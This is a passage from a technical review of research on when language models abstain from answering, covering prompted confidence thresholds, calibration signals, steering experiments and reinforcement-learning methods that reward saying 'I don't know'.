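Moon separated the two faults differently, by telling the model the probability that its answer was correct. The prompt showed a model its own earlier answer to a question, gave that probability (for example, 70%), and added the scoring rule. The model then had to give the answer or abstain. At 70%, it should answer when the threshold is 0.5 and abstain when it is 0.9. At 40% it should abstain under both thresholds, and at 95% it should answer under both.

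To measure responsiveness, Moon took the model's probability of choosing to answer at a threshold of 0.5, subtracted its probability of doing so at 0.9, and averaged this difference over stated probabilities between 60% and 85%. Moon then subtracted the average difference for 20%, 40% and 95%, where the threshold should not affect the choice. A model that followed the rule exactly would score 1, and one that ignored the threshold would score 0.

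The 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037. A model can respond to the threshold and still score below 1 if it shifts gradually around the right cut-off, but even a fairly gentle shift would score about 0.22.

The test isolates the use of the threshold better in some models than in others. OLMo 3 largely used the probability it was given. Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 relied about as much on their own assessment of the answer, so their low scores may partly reflect a difference between that assessment and the stated probability. When Moon removed the question and posed only the abstract choice, the average score rose to 0.182, and the Tulu 3 checkpoints scored between 0.30 and 0.51. The science questions and the boxes differed in a similar way.

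Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did much better with the question present, scoring 0.46 and 0.31, though on only 20 questions each. Both seem able to compare a given probability with a threshold. But when they had to judge their own answers, with the "I abstain" line in the prompt, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention by only 3.4 and 2.6 points. Either they had no usable estimate of their own accuracy or they didn't apply the threshold to it.

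### The penalty and the words around it

Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, changed the penalty and the instruction separately. They removed the correct option from multiple-choice maths questions and let the model choose a remaining option or reply "ABSTAIN". The prompt still offered 4 points for a correct answer and 0 for abstaining.

The test uses questions that each model had solved every time when the correct option was present, and measures whether the model rejects the list when that option is missing. A wrong answer here isn't a failure of knowledge in the usual sense, since the model could find the correct option when it was listed.

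Across six models, raising the penalty for a wrong answer from half a point to 2 points changed the rate of wrong choices by at most 1.5 percentage points. Telling the models to abstain if none of the choices was correct had a much larger effect, lowering the rate in all six by 8 to 30 points compared with a prompt that gave only the payoffs. Gemini-3.0-Flash, for example, chose a wrong option on 31% of these questions when given only the payoffs and on 9% with that instruction added. Adding "If you are unsure, answer ABSTAIN" instead left its rate at about 33%.

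The small effect of the penalty is only weak evidence that models ignore penalties. With these payoffs, the three penalties imply confidence thresholds for answering of only 11%, 20% and 33%. A model that wrongly believed one of the remaining options was correct would pick it at all three, and a model that noticed the problem would abstain at all three. The effect of the wording is more informative. A line about being unsure did little for models that had worked out an answer, while a line about the specific problem gave them something to check.

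Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, one of the newer models in these experiments, chose a wrong option on 19% of the questions it could solve. Kim and Jung tested it at only one penalty, so their result doesn't show whether it responds to the size of the penalty.

RiskEval, a 2026 evaluation by Wang and colleagues, varied the penalty for errors on questions where it should have affected whether models abstained. According to Moon, abstention barely changed as the penalty rose, but applying a threshold to the models' stated confidence afterwards improved their scores. That would mean the stated confidence contained useful information that the models didn't use when deciding whether to answer.

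### Why the results differ

The four frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested show the clearest increase in abstention with the threshold among these experiments. Moon reports that Kumaran and colleagues (2026) also found large models abstaining more as an instructed threshold rose, though not as much as the rule required. Moon's own small models didn't abstain more, and the wording can't explain this because it was the same. The type of question is also an unlikely explanation. On SimpleQA Verified, which is close to the set that Kalai and colleagues used, Moon's four released models also scored below the always-abstain baseline at 0.75 and 0.9, but none abstained detectably more at the higher threshold. The difference is therefore probably due to the models themselves. Size may be part of it, because in three model families the larger version responded more when Moon supplied the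 probability.

It is harder to explain why the frontier models that Mohamadi and colleagues tested barely abstained more often when the penalty for errors rose. Their prompts gave the penalty and left the model to work out how confident it should be before answering, whereas Kalai and colleagues stated that threshold. Stating the threshold may have helped, but when Kalai and colleagues ran a small check with penalties instead, the results suggested similar performance.

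The tasks also differ. On SimpleQA, the four models got between 37% and 71% of plain questions right, so many of their answers should have been in doubt. On a maths problem, a model can work its way to a definite number, which may leave it nearly certain even if it has made a slip. That doesn't explain why abstention was also rare on GPQA, where the questions are hard. But GPQA is multiple-choice, so a model always has a plausible answer to pick, and Wu and colleagues found low refusal rates on the same questions.

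The two experiments also used different generations of models. One included Gemini 2.5 Pro and the other Gemini 3 Pro, and later models may simply be better at following a scoring rule. Because the task, the wording and the models all differed, we can't tell from the results how much each contributed. Giving both sets of models the same SimpleQA and GSM8K questions, once with a threshold and once with the equivalent penalty, would separate these effects.

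## Do prompted models decline the questions they would get wrong?

Prompted models are usually better than chance at declining the questions they would get wrong, but often not by much. A model that declined every question it would get wrong and none that it would get right would have a J of 1. In the experiments below, J ranges from almost 0 to about 0.5.

To decline the questions it would get wrong, a model must base its decision on an internal confidence estimate that is higher for right answers than for wrong ones, and decline the questions it is least confident about first. To follow a stated confidence threshold, its estimates must also be accurate. For example, a model that is 99% confident in all its right answers and 95% confident in all its wrong ones separates them perfectly, but it would answer every question if told to answer only when more than 90% confident.

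### Asking a model how sure it is

Researchers mostly use three signals of what a model knows. Verbal confidence and P(True) both concern an answer the model has already given. P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is the probability that the model knows the answer to a question, estimated before it answers. Moon credits *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) with introducing P(True) and P(IK). Kadavath and colleagues trained an added output to produce P(IK), whereas Moon asked each model whether it knew the answer and used the probability it gave to "yes".

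Moon tested all three signals on the 12 small checkpoints. One way to judge a signal is to pick a right answer and a wrong answer at random and see how often the signal is higher for the right one. For a useless signal, this happens 50% of the time. For P(True), it happened 66% to 83% of the time, depending on the checkpoint, and for P(IK), 68% to 77%. For verbal confidence, the range was 51% to 83% when Moon averaged over the numbers a model might have stated.

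So most of these models rank their answers usably, but the confidence they state is far too high. The released Tulu 3 stated at least 90% confidence in 99% of its answers. The 12 checkpoints were right on only 35% to 61% of questions when Moon made them answer every one.

### Does confidence influence the decision?

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether models use confidence signals when they decide to abstain. They converted 1,000 SimpleQA questions to multiple choice, with one correct option and three wrong ones, and gave them to GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, a DeepSeek model with 671 billion weights and a Qwen model with 80 billion. They left Llama 3.1 70B out of the analysis because it abstained only 4% of the time.

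In the first phase, the models had to pick one of the four options. Kumaran and colleagues took the probability a model gave to its chosen option as its confidence. The raw probabilities were much too high, so they rescaled them using a separate set of 1,000 questions. In a separate prompt, they also showed each model its answer and asked it to rate its confidence on a ten-step verbal scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The models could not yet abstain, so the option of abstaining can't have affected either measure.

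The second phase added abstaining as a fifth option. A model's confidence in the first phase predicted whether it would abstain on a question far better than did the question's difficulty, its topic and wording, or how closely Wikipedia text matched it. For GPT-4o, a 10-point increase in confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 points. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%.

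That links abstention to confidence, but it doesn't show whether the models declined the questions they would have got wrong. Kumaran and colleagues didn't ask for a guess after each abstention, so J can only be estimated. The estimates in the table assume that a model answering every question in the second phase would have got as many right as it did in the first.

| | Right, no option to abstain | Abstained | Right, among answers given | Declined, of those it would get wrong | Declined, of those it would get right | Estimated J |
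|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64% | 57% | 69% | 63% | 53% | 0.10 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55% | 27% | 57% | 31% | 25% | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 68% | 82% | 77% | 87% | 80% | 0.07 |
| Qwen 80B | 66% | 44% | 71% | 53% | 39% | 0.14 |

(For Gemma and Qwen, Kumaran and colleagues give the accuracy of answered questions as 60.5% and 73.1%, which doesn't fit their own counts of right, wrong and declined questions. The table uses the counts.)

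These values are low. GPT-4o declined more than half of the questions it would have answered correctly, and its accuracy on the questions it still answered rose by only 5 points. It could have chosen much better using its confidence, which was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one 90% of the time on the questions used for rescaling.

The prompt may partly explain this result. It falsely warned that some questions might have no correct option, and it told the model to abstain if it saw no "clearly correct answer". A model could therefore abstain because it treated a question as one with no correct option.

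Another reason is that the probability of the chosen option accounted for only part of the decision to abstain. Verbal confidence added to the prediction in all four models, even though it was worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Kumaran and colleagues take this as a sign that models evaluate their answers through a process separate from the one that produces them. They may be right, but a decision that relies on the less accurate signal will more often decline questions the model would have answered correctly.

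### Changing the confidence directly

Confidence and abstention could be correlated because something else affects both. In the third phase, Kumaran and colleagues therefore changed Gemma's internal state and observed the effect on abstention. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. They took 50 questions that Gemma had answered correctly: 25 on which it strongly favoured its best option over abstaining, and 25 on which it did so only weakly. They averaged the activations for each group and subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction that they could add to or subtract from Gemma's activations while it worked on 500 new questions.

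Gemma abstained on about 28% of questions without any push, 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence, and 7% with the strongest push towards high confidence. A statistical breakdown attributed 67% of the effect to a shift in probability from the abstention option to the real answers, and 26% to a change in how Gemma turned a given level of confidence into a decision.

This shows that abstention depends on something in those activations. It is less certain that this is confidence in being correct, because the two groups of questions differed in how likely Gemma was to answer rather than abstain. A direction built from that difference might change how likely Gemma is to abstain without involving any estimate of correctness. The breakdown has a similar problem, because the probability of the abstention option is part of the supposed cause and is also nearly the same thing as the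 outcome.

The extra abstentions were also poorly chosen. As the share of questions answered fell from 93% to 33.5%, accuracy on those questions rose only from 53.7% to 59.2%.

### Following an instructed threshold

In the last phase, the prompt told the model to estimate its chance of being correct without writing it down. If the chance was above a threshold, the model was to answer. Otherwise, it was to reply "5" to ask an all-knowing model for help. The threshold ran from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. All four models abstained more as the threshold rose, and confidence from the first phase still predicted which questions they declined.

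GPT-4o abstained far more than the instruction called for. Moon notes that it declined 47% of questions at a threshold of 10%. It should have answered every question at that threshold, because even a random pick among four options has a 25% chance of being right.

Kumaran and colleagues fitted a simple rule to GPT-4o's decisions, which helps explain the figure. Leaving out a small adjustment for difficulty, the instructed threshold at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain was

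threshold = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6,

with both in percent. A model that followed the instruction would have a threshold equal to its confidence. For GPT-4o, a confidence of 80% gives a threshold of only about 46%. Working backwards from a threshold of 10% gives a confidence of about 60%, so below that level it was more likely to abstain than answer. The offer of expert help may have encouraged this, as abstaining looks more attractive when it leads to a correct answer.

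Raising the threshold also did little for accuracy. Each 10-point increase made GPT-4o's remaining answers only about 1 point more accurate.

The other models followed different rules. DeepSeek came closest to the instruction on average. When its confidence was 80%, it was equally likely to answer or decline at a threshold of 76%, though its decisions changed only gradually as the threshold varied around that point. At the same confidence, Gemma was equally likely to answer or decline at a threshold of 53.5%.

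Gemma's result also depended on the prompt's wording. With GPT-4o's prompt, Gemma abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%, and only about a third of the time above that. Kumaran and colleagues had another model write 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced 100% abstention at a threshold of 100%. Thirteen of the 20 produced more than 80% abstention at that threshold. Their choice is reasonable for studying how confidence affects abstention once a model abstains at all, but the result doesn't show how Gemma would respond if a user worded the threshold differently.

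### Could the model's own signals choose better?

If a model made full use of what it can tell about its answers when deciding which questions to decline, ranking the answers by P(True) would not choose any better. Moon tested this by comparing the two methods at matched coverage. If a checkpoint declined 200 questions under the plain scoring rule, for example, Moon took the 200 answers with the lowest P(True) and counted how many correct answers each method discarded.

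When the checkpoints made their own decisions to abstain, they discarded an average of 6.8 more correct answers per 100 abstentions than when abstention was based on P(True), with a 95% interval from 1.2 to 12.2. They discarded 5.9 fewer than with P(IK), though that interval just included zero. The difference from P(True) varied widely between checkpoints, from 29 fewer correct answers discarded to 19 more.

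The result also depends on the counting method. Moon used a model's replies to a prompt that forbade abstaining to estimate what it would have said when it abstained. But the model sometimes answered differently under the two prompts, and in those cases the forced reply is a poor guide to the answer it gave or withheld. Moon therefore ran two checks. One used only questions on which the forced answer matched the answer to a plain question, and the other scored each reply that did not abstain by whether that reply was itself correct.

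| Extra correct answers lost per 100 abstentions | Compared with P(True) | Compared with P(IK) |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis, 12 checkpoints | 6.8 | −5.9 |
| Only questions with matching answers | 1.3 | 7.9 |
| Each answer scored on its own correctness | 14.8 | 2.1 |
| Four checkpoints, language-model grader | 9.7 | 0.2 |
| The same four, phrase-matching grader | 29.6 | 17.2 |

The last two rows show the effect of the grader. The phrase-matching program misses abstentions that a model doesn't state openly, so only four checkpoints had enough abstentions to compare, and for those the gap was several times larger. The language-model grader is more believable because it matched human labels better. Even so, the gap ranges from 1.3 to 14.8 under one grader, depending on which answers count, so the comparison can't establish how much better P(True) selects.

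With the "I abstain" line in the prompt, Moon found no clear difference. The checkpoints then answered only 7% to 9% of the questions, and their forced answers to those questions were right about 85% of the time. The same number of answers chosen by P(True) were right 87% to 89% of the time, and the same number chosen at random would have been right 47% of the time. So under that prompt the models were quite good at choosing which few questions to answer.

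Whether the checkpoints answered was much less closely related to their stated confidence. Under the plain scoring rule, they were only 6 percentage points more likely to answer when their stated confidence was above the threshold than when it was below.

### A prompt designed to improve targeting

Zong and colleagues tried to help a prompted model choose better with I-CALM, a prompt whose three parts are each modelled on something a person might consider before answering. The first asks the model to state its confidence in its answer, which is meant to make it assess what it knows. The second gives the payoffs, which in the main version are 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know". The third lists the five principles, which include making no assumptions without evidence and taking responsibility for one's words. Zong and colleagues draw these principles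 from philosophical work on assertion, in particular Timothy Williamson's view that one should assert something only if one knows it.

In the second stage of the test, the model must give its best guess after each "I don't know". The guess shows whether abstaining prevented an error or withheld a correct answer, so J can be calculated directly instead of estimated. Careless guesses would make the abstentions look better aimed than they were, but this probably had little effect, because the share of questions these models got right, guesses included, stayed close to their accuracy when they weren't allowed to abstain.

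The table gives J on PopQA for the plain permission instruction and the full prompt. The middle column gives J for a simple alternative, which ranks answers by verbal confidence and keeps the highest-ranked ones until it reaches the same coverage as the full prompt.

| J on PopQA | Plain permission | Ranking by verbal confidence | Full I-CALM prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.345 | 0.482 | 0.444 |
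| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 0.306 | 0.328 | 0.380 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.006 | 0.275 | 0.490 |

The full prompt beat plain permission on all three models. The Gemini comparison is the most informative because coverage was about 70% under both prompts. The full prompt caught 50% of Gemini's errors instead of 47% and kept 88% of its correct answers instead of 84%, a modest improvement. Llama improved much more, mainly because it had declined nearly every question under plain permission, which forces J close to 0.

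The advantage over ranking by confidence is less consistent. Zong and colleagues report an average improvement of 28.7% across three models, with a loss of 8% for GPT-5 mini and gains of 16% for Gemini and 78% for Llama. At the same coverage, 32.3% of the GPT-5 mini answers selected by confidence were wrong, compared with 35.5% of those the model chose to give under the full prompt, which included all the extra guidance.

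Llama's result also shows that a model can choose fairly well which questions to decline even when its stated confidence is badly off. Under the full prompt, its stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by an average of about 45 percentage points, yet it had the highest J of the three models.

### What each part of the prompt does

Zong and colleagues removed one part at a time, using GPT-5 mini on PopQA. Plain permission is included for comparison.

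| GPT-5 mini on PopQA | Coverage | Risk | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | 56% | 36% | 0.44 |
| Without payoffs | 76% | 43% | 0.33 |
| Without stated confidence | 25% | 26% | 0.30 |
| Without principles | 68% | 42% | 0.38 |
| Plain permission | 29% | 22% | 0.345 |

Every removal lowered J, but each also changed coverage, which affects J even when a model's ranking of its answers stays the same. The lower J therefore doesn't show that each part improves the ranking. Zong and colleagues plotted risk against abstention for all their payoff settings, with and without the principles, and the points lay close to a single curve. This suggests that the payoffs and principles mostly affect how much GPT-5 mini abstains, and have less effect on how well it ranks its answers.

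Asking the model to state its confidence seems to be an exception. Without that request, the model answered fewer questions than when it was simply allowed to say "I don't know", and it got more of those answers wrong, so by any measure it was worse at choosing which questions to answer. Asking for a confidence score may therefore help the model choose, as Zong and colleagues believe, at least when the prompt also contains payoffs and principles.

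The pattern held fairly well elsewhere. The comparison covered three versions of the prompt, all asking for confidence: one with payoffs only for right and wrong answers, one that also rewarded abstaining, and the full prompt, which included the principles. J was highest under the full prompt in 14 of 15 combinations of model and question set. For Gemini and Llama, adding the principles produced the largest gain, even though they contain no guidance on how confident the model should be.

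### Rewarding abstention and penalizing errors

With a reward for abstaining, the certainty needed to answer changes slightly from the earlier formula. If a correct answer earns α, a wrong one loses β and an abstention earns γ, answering pays when αp − β(1 − p) is greater than γ, or

p > (β + γ)/(α + β).

The main version of the prompt therefore implies a threshold of 1.4/2, or 70%. Zong and colleagues made each payoff 100 times larger in turn and measured how many of its wrong answers GPT-5 mini replaced with abstentions and how many of its correct answers it still gave.

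| Correct / wrong / abstain | Certainty needed to answer | Errors caught | Correct answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / −1 / 0.4 | 70% | 48% | 90% |
| 100 / −1 / 0.4 | 1.4% | 40% | 94% |
| 1 / −100 / 0.4 | 99.4% | 47% | 91% |
| 1 / −1 / 40 | Should never answer | 78% | 68% |

(The first row differs from the full prompt because these tests appear to leave out the principles.)

The reward for abstaining had by far the largest effect. The penalty for errors had almost none, which fits the earlier finding that models barely react to the size of a penalty. A penalty of 100 should have made GPT-5 mini answer only when almost certain, but its behaviour hardly changed. The model didn't weigh rewards correctly either. When abstaining earned 40 points and a correct answer earned 1, it should have declined every question, but it still gave about two thirds of its correct answers.

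Moon's small models didn't abstain more when the reward for abstaining rose from 0.5 to 0.9. Moon suggests that the two results are compatible if whether the prompt rewards abstaining at all matters more than the size of the reward. The models and prompts also differ, so this remains a guess.

The full prompt does worse when judged by the stated payoffs. Declining every PopQA question would earn 0.4 points per question. The reported coverage and risk imply scores of about 0.34 for GPT-5 mini, 0.37 for Gemini and 0.21 for Llama. All three would have scored higher by declining every question, since fewer than 70% of the answers they gave were right. By the same payoffs, GPT-5 mini's replies under plain permission would have earned about 0.45. Its decisions about which questions to decline were less well targeted, as measured by J, but it declined enough of them that 78% of its remaining answers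 were right.

### Three effects on accuracy

The same instruction to abstain can raise or lower a model's "accuracy", depending on the denominator. It can reduce the number of correct answers the model gives, raise the share of its given answers that are correct, and change how many questions it could get right if it had to answer them all. The table separates these effects for PopQA. The last column is calculated from the reported coverage, risk and share of correct answers kept.

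| | Correct answers given, of all questions | Correct, among answers given | Correct if it had to answer everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, no permission | 45% | 47% | 46% |
| GPT-5 mini, plain permission | 23% | 78% | 48% |
| GPT-5 mini, full prompt | 36% | 65% | 45% |
| Gemini, no permission | 56% | 56% | 56% |
| Gemini, plain permission | 48% | 68% | 57% |
| Gemini, full prompt | 48% | 68% | 54% |
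| Llama, no permission | 31% | 32% | 31% |
| Llama, full prompt | 22% | 49% | 27% |

Plain permission cut the share of questions GPT-5 mini answered correctly from 45% to 23%, but raised the accuracy of the answers it gave from 47% to 78%. Both changes came from withholding answers, not from a change in what the model knew. The last column barely moved for GPT-5 mini or Gemini, and for Llama it fell by about 4 points.

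A model's accuracy limits what better targeting can achieve. Without permission to abstain, GPT-5 mini got 87% of SimpleQA Verified questions wrong. If a prompt could make it decline exactly those questions, it would make no errors, but it would answer only about one question in eight.

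## How is abstention trained into a model's weights?

To train a model to abstain, a developer needs a way to decide which questions the model should decline. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer decides in advance by testing the model and labelling each question as known or unknown. In reinforcement learning, the developer sets only the rewards, and the model learns from its own attempts when abstaining yields a higher reward than answering.

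### Labelling questions by testing the model

Yang and colleagues trained Llama 2 Chat, an open model from Meta, on 8,000 questions from TriviaQA. They had the model answer each question ten times and computed the share of correct answers. If that share reached a cut-off, they labelled the question known and paired it with one of the model's correct answers. Otherwise they labelled it unknown and paired it with a fixed refusal, such as "I apologize, but I'm not able to provide an answer to the question."

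Because the target answers come from the model itself, the training shouldn't add new facts. For comparison, Yang and colleagues also trained a model on the reference answers to the unknown questions, about a quarter of the set. This model declined none of the TriviaQA test questions that the original model couldn't answer. Its accuracy also fell to 87.7% on 1,000 easy questions that the original model had answered correctly. They suspect that training a model to give answers it doesn't know teaches it to make things up.

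They tried three ways of turning the ten answers into training examples:

- **Absolute** uses a cut-off of 0.1, so one correct answer in ten is enough to make a question known.
- **Confidence** uses the same labels but adds a statement of confidence before each known answer, such as "I'm about 90% confident". One version uses numbers and another uses words.
- **Multisample** has no cut-off. It turns all ten answers into separate examples and replaces each wrong one with a refusal, so the training set becomes ten times larger.

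The table shows the training examples that each variant would produce for three questions.

| Correct answers out of 10 | Absolute | Confidence | Multisample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | The answer | The answer, with 90% confidence | 9 answers, 1 refusal |
| 3 | The answer | The answer, with 30% confidence | 3 answers, 7 refusals |
| 0 | A refusal | A refusal | 10 refusals |

The cut-off of 0.1 is very lenient because it trains the model to answer even questions that it gets wrong nine times out of ten. This makes sense only if a wrong answer loses at most about 0.11 points. Multisample is probably stricter in practice. If a model learns the mix of answers and refusals and then gives its most probable reply, it should decline most questions that it gets wrong more often than right. This would explain why Multisample declined more of both the known and the unknown questions than Absolute did.

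R-Tuning, a 2024 method by Hanning Zhang and colleagues, also labels questions by testing the model. According to *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), the developer then trains the model to answer "I don't know" to the questions it got wrong and to give the correct answer to the rest.

Jha and colleagues compared R-Tuning labels with random ones. They used Granite-3.3-2B, a small open model from IBM, and MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. They trained one copy of the model on R-Tuning labels and another with "I don't know" as the target for a random 30% of questions. They then trained both copies with reinforcement learning, using the same rewards.

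| Granite on MedMCQA | Declined | Right, among answers given |
|---|---|---|
| Before training, with an "I don't know" option | 7% | 48% |
| Random labels | 21% | 49% |
| R-Tuning labels | 8% | 51% |

Random labels tripled the abstention rate but, as expected, barely changed the accuracy of the remaining answers, because the labels contain no information about what the model knows. R-Tuning didn't clearly do better than random labels. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few percentage points may be due to chance.

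### Learning from rewards

Labels made before training can go out of date as the model improves. Reinforcement learning avoids this because it keeps testing the model. Reinforced Hesitation, the method that Mohamadi and colleagues propose, repeats these steps:

1. Take a batch of 256 problems and add an instruction about abstaining to each.
2. Have the current model write eight replies to each problem.
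3. Score each reply by the rule given earlier (1, 0 or −λ). A reply that the program can't read costs half as much again as a wrong answer.
4. Subtract the average reward of the eight replies from each reply's own reward.
5. Change the weights so that replies with above-average rewards become more probable and those with below-average rewards become less probable.

Steps 4 and 5 are a version of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for training models to reason. Comparing replies to the same problem makes abstention depend on how hard the problem is. The next table shows how this works for three problems with λ = 2.

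| Right / wrong / "I don't know" | Average reward | Right answer, relative to average | Wrong answer, relative to average | "I don't know", relative to average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 / 1 / 1 | 0.5 | +0.5 | −2.5 | −0.5 |
| 4 / 2 / 2 | 0 | +1 | −2 | 0 |
| 1 / 5 / 2 | −1.125 | +2.125 | −0.875 | +1.125 |

"I don't know" always earns 0, but training makes the model less likely to say it on the easiest of these problems and more likely to say it on the hardest. With a penalty of 2 for a wrong answer, answering and abstaining earn the same average reward when two thirds of the answers are right. The developer never has to label a problem as known or unknown.

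For logic puzzles, the instruction tells the model to reply "I don't know" if it isn't confident or the problem seems too complex. For maths and medical questions, the instruction also states the rewards, including the penalty.

Such an instruction may be necessary, because reinforcement learning can only reinforce replies that a model produces. Jha and colleagues told Granite to answer maths problems only if certain, but it abstained just 0.03% of the time. After reinforcement learning with a reward for abstaining, it got 66% of problems right instead of 46%, but never abstained. They attribute this to insufficient exploration. Supervised fine-tuning with random "I don't know" labels gave the model enough abstentions to reinforce, and after subsequent reinforcement learning it abstained on 39% of problems.

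Other methods use different rewards. TruthRL (Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses a fixed set of three rewards, which Mohamadi and colleagues describe as close to their own with λ = 1. Jha and colleagues fix the rewards for right and wrong answers at 1 and −1 and vary the reward r for abstaining. This is the same rule on another scale, with

λ = (1 + r)/(1 − r).

A reward of 0.3 for abstaining, for example, is equivalent to a penalty of about 1.9 for errors.

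### What happens as the penalty rises

Mohamadi and colleagues trained separate copies of a model with different penalties and otherwise nearly identical settings. Their first task was a logic puzzle about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The model has to work out which of five to seven people are knights from what they say about each other. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba, on 80,000 of these puzzles.

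With no penalty, the model almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With a penalty of λ = 1, it declined about 60% of the hard puzzles and 10% of the easy ones, and its errors fell below 2%. The exact error rate is uncertain because another result for the same model has it getting 77.5% right and declining 19.5%, which leaves about 3% wrong. An appendix caption gives error rates of 10% to 15% for the highest penalties, which contradicts the rest of the paper.

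The model could solve many of the puzzles it declined. When Mohamadi and colleagues asked the λ = 1 model each question up to 64 times, stopping once it answered, it got 92.5% of the puzzles right and about 7% wrong. In a sample of 44 abstentions, the model gave a reason such as "This is taking too long" in 59% and said the puzzle was too hard in only 23%. The researchers had also prompted it to abstain if it couldn't finish within the length limit. On these puzzles, "I don't know" often means that one attempt failed rather than that the model lacks a fact.

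They then tested the method with Qwen3.5-4B on competition maths problems from the two hardest levels of the MATH benchmark, and with Qwen3-1.7B on medical questions from MedMCQA. The medical questions are the closest of the three tasks to a test of factual knowledge.

| Penalty λ | Accuracy needed to answer | MATH: wrong | MATH: declined | MATH: right, among answers given | MedMCQA: wrong | MedMCQA: declined | MedMCQA: right, among answers given |
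|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 11.4% | 0.1% | 88.6% | 49.9% | 0.02% | 50.1% |
| 1 | 50% | 6.3% | 6.1% | 93.3% | 21.9% | 46% | 59.3% |
| 2 | 67% | 6.1% | 8.2% | 93.4% | 5.2% | 79% | 75.5% |
| 5 | 83% | 5.2% | 13.0% | 94.0% | 0.9% | 93% | 87.0% |
| 10 | 91% | 2.75% | 34.4% | 95.8% | – | 99.6% | – |

On both tasks, a higher penalty led to fewer errors and more abstentions. In every row with a penalty and a reported accuracy, the answers were accurate enough to beat the always-abstain baseline. The frontier models in earlier experiments often failed to beat it when the penalty was only in the prompt. The MATH results may slightly overstate performance, because Mohamadi and colleagues used the same problems to choose which saved copy of each model to report.

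Raising λ from 0 to 5 reduced correct answers much more on the medical questions, from 50% to 6% of all questions, than on MATH, where they fell from 88% to 82%. A small model that can answer about half of a set of exam questions correctly, but rarely with high confidence, has few answers that it can give safely.

On MATH, the models trained with a penalty tended to decline harder problems. The model trained without a penalty solved 88.5% of all the problems but only 34% of those that the λ = 1 model usually declined. It solved 75% of those that the λ = 10 model usually declined, so the λ = 10 model gave up many correct answers. But with a penalty of 10, answering those problems at 75% accuracy would lose points on average, so declining them was mostly the right choice under that reward.

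### Collapse into constant abstention

With λ = 20, the puzzle model declined everything and so earned 0 points, although a much better policy was possible. The model trained with λ = 10 would have averaged 0.56 points per puzzle at a penalty of 20. The near-total abstention on medical questions at λ = 10 is easier to justify. At that penalty, answering scores better than declining only if accuracy is above 91%, and none of the other medical models exceeded 87%, even on the few questions it answered.

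Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, explain how a model can end up declining problems it can solve. They first add λ to all three rewards, which doesn't change how replies compare. Abstaining then earns λ, a correct answer earns 1 + λ, and a wrong answer earns 0. If answers are right with probability p, answering earns p(1 + λ) on average.

Now suppose a model writes n replies to a problem and k of them are abstentions. Relative to the group average, the expected rewards are

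abstaining: ((n − k)/n) × (λ − p(1 + λ))

answering: (k/n) × (p(1 + λ) − λ).

Whenever a group contains both kinds of reply, training therefore favours abstaining if λ is greater than p(1 + λ). The two are equal at the critical penalty,

λ* = p/(1 − p).

This is the threshold rule from earlier, solved for the penalty, except that p is now the model's average accuracy when it answers, measured across many problems before reinforcement learning begins. Ideally the model would apply the rule to each problem separately and keep answering the easy ones. But an update on one problem also changes the weights the model uses on every other problem, so if abstaining earns more reward on average, the model may start to decline easy problems too. Bottman and Oblomkov estimated this spillover on a separate logic task and found that an update early in training shifted the model's choice by a similar amount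 on nearly all problems.

They tested the critical penalty on Qwen2.5-1.5B and GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. The model was right 70.1% of the time when it answered, so the critical penalty λ* was 0.701/0.299, or 2.34. They trained the model for 100 steps at penalties below and above this value and tested it on 500 other problems.

| Penalty | λ | Runs | Declined after training |
|---|---|---|---|
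| λ*/4 | 0.6 | 2 | 1% and 3% |
| 0.8λ* | 1.9 | 1 | 3% |
| 1.25λ* | 2.9 | 1 | About 6% |
| 4λ* | 9.4 | 2 | 99% or more in both |

Before training, the model abstained 2% of the time. After training, its decision to abstain depended on more than how well it could solve the problem. At four times the critical penalty, it declined even the problems it had solved in all eight attempts before training. Below the critical penalty, it still answered most of the problems it should have declined given its original accuracy on them.

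The run at 1.25λ* avoided collapse because the model's accuracy improved during training. At that penalty, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining once accuracy exceeds 75%, and the model passed this level within 40 steps, while it was still answering most problems. At 4λ*, it needed 90% accuracy but reached only 77% to 80% before it stopped answering. After that, it could hardly recover, because when all eight replies in a group are abstentions, there is no better reply to reinforce. The "race" in the paper's title is between answers becoming more accurate and answers disappearing.

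A race might also explain a result from Mohamadi and colleagues. At λ = 10, abstention on easy puzzles rose to 97% around step 80, then fell to 10% by step 300. They interpret this as the model learning when to abstain. Bottman and Oblomkov suggest that the model nearly collapsed, then recovered as its answers improved. Neither explanation has been tested directly on those puzzles.

The formula fits some of Jha and colleagues' results. With a reward of 0.3 for abstaining, equivalent to a penalty of λ = 1.9, Granite declined every medical question and the larger Qwen-3-4B declined 41%. Before training, Granite was right on 48% of the questions it answered and Qwen on 71%, so their critical penalties were about 0.9 and 2.4. The penalty of 1.9 was therefore above Granite's critical value and below Qwen's.

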